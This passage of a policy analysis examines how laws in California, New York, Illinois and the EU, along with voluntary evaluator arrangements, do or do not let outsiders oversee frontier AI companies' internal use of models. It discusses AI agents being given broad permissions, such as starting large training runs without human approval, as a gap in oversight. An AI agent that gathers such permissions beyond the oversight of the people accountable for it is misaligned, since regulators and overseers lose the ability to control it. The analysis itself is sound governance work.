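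The EU code comes closest to covering this kind of change. It lists "access to additional tools" among the changes that can require a new version of a Model Report. A developer that gave its agents a way to launch training runs might have to reconsider whether its safety case still held. But the duty applies only if the developer has reason to think the change has "materially undermined" that case, and regulators mostly have to trust the developer's judgement.

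Regulators could check these judgements better if they could see the evidence themselves. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. Under California's and New York's laws, regulators receive a company's summary but not the evaluation data behind it, and have no independent way to verify it. A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. However, the department would first need to know which company to ask, and it would have no reason to ask about a model used only inside the company that built it.

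Illinois's auditors will be able to check more, but they will mainly examine whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework. If the framework requires engineers to approve large runs, the auditors could confirm that they do. But if it doesn't cover agents' permissions, the auditors could find full compliance at a company where agents run the whole cluster.

### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

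Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. That was short compared with the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 internally before releasing it in 2023. But in six weeks at OpenAI's October rate, agents would do about 240 workdays of activity per researcher.

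If a company announces an AI system 42 days after first using it internally, and reporting dates are three months apart and unrelated to the company's plans, there is about a 46% chance that one falls within those six weeks. With reports every six months, the chance is about 23%. On the three-month schedule, the first reporting date would on average fall about 46 days after internal use begins, which is after the announcement.

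The table shows what outsiders would have learned under each set of rules. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so their rows show what would happen with a similar model once the laws take effect.

| Rules | Routine information for regulators by day 42 | Deadline to report a qualifying incident found on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 46% chance of a reporting date; a confidential summary if the company had assessed the model | Day 25 |
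| New York | The same, on a three-month schedule | Day 13 |
| Illinois | The same, plus a 12% chance that a yearly audit began | Day 13 |
| EU | The company's general framework; perhaps a Model Report, if internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Depends on the incident |

The public would probably have learned even less. California requires a transparency report only when a company gives outsiders a model to use, and sharing it mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Anthropic could therefore let METR test an early version without publishing anything. Starting in 2027, the state will publish yearly totals of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish the internal-use summaries in any form.

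A report at the start of internal use would close most of this gap. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the deployment is safe. They designed a single format to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU, which should limit the extra work. With such a report, regulators could have learned about Mythos Preview around day 0. They would still need later updates, because a company can widen an agent's permissions long after the first report.

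### Access that companies offer voluntarily

Companies have promised outsiders more access than the laws require. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are supposed to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. An evaluator with this access could notice a change in agents' permissions within days instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

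Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might also disqualify Accenture as an auditor, depending on how the state interprets it. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access or reporting.

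Unpaid reviewers can face limits too. METR took no payment for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it behaved as intended. METR had broader access for its later study of Anthropic's research pace, but Anthropic redacted much of the most important evidence.

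California and Illinois both let companies remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish. But a company that does so must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Voluntary reports would be easier to trust if companies followed the same rule when redacting them.

In late September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits the companies to using independent external auditors. These auditors could start work before Illinois's auditors do in 2028. However, the accord is voluntary, and companies keep considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of the industry, which may produce more evidence because the commission can compel companies to hand over documents.

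Developers currently report more about delegation than the laws of California, New York and Illinois require. None of these laws requires a measure like Anthropic's automation index or OpenAI's figures on agents' running time. But a company can change its measures or stop publishing them whenever it likes.

### Proposals for earlier and better information

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory and standard across companies. Some of the data, such as how a company divides its research spending, would help predict whether progress will accelerate. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make, would help detect an acceleration that had already begun.

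The proposals about oversight would reveal the most about control. Under them, companies would report how they decide whether to broaden agents' internal use, how agents take part in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee the agents, and what incidents occur. If the reports described actual practice as well as written procedures, a regulator could see a company move from approving large runs beforehand to reviewing them afterwards.

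They also suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test a system before its developer uses it internally, or place evaluators inside some companies to audit or supervise research. Such testing would have given outsiders information about Mythos Preview before day 0, but little about the access the company granted later. The two measures would therefore work better together.

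Testing every new model before internal use could delay research, but the delay might be small at first. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of most AI research for 14 days, and evaluators could test it during that time. Longer evaluations would delay research more, especially if new models arrived faster. Chan and colleagues accept that delay is a real drawback, since faster AI research might bring medical cures and other benefits sooner. They would therefore apply the strongest requirements only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold, and they acknowledge that choosing the threshold involves difficult trade-offs.

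Some of the paper's proposals would do more than require companies to report information. Governments could limit how much AI systems' capabilities may increase in a given period, require some automated research to run on isolated networks, or prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These powers could restrain a company that ignored its evaluators' findings, but the paper warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. For example, officials might approve that company's safety tests in a week and leave its rivals waiting for months. Reporting requirements carry less of this risk, because a regulator that only receives information can't stop anyone's research.

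Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these measures in advance, since rapid progress could outpace normal policymaking. Illinois's legislature sent its bill to the governor in June 2026, and the audits start 18 months later. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. New York may be able to act faster on one of the gaps. Its new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Without a new law, the office could perhaps define "extensive" internal use to include any model that can start large training runs without a person's approval.
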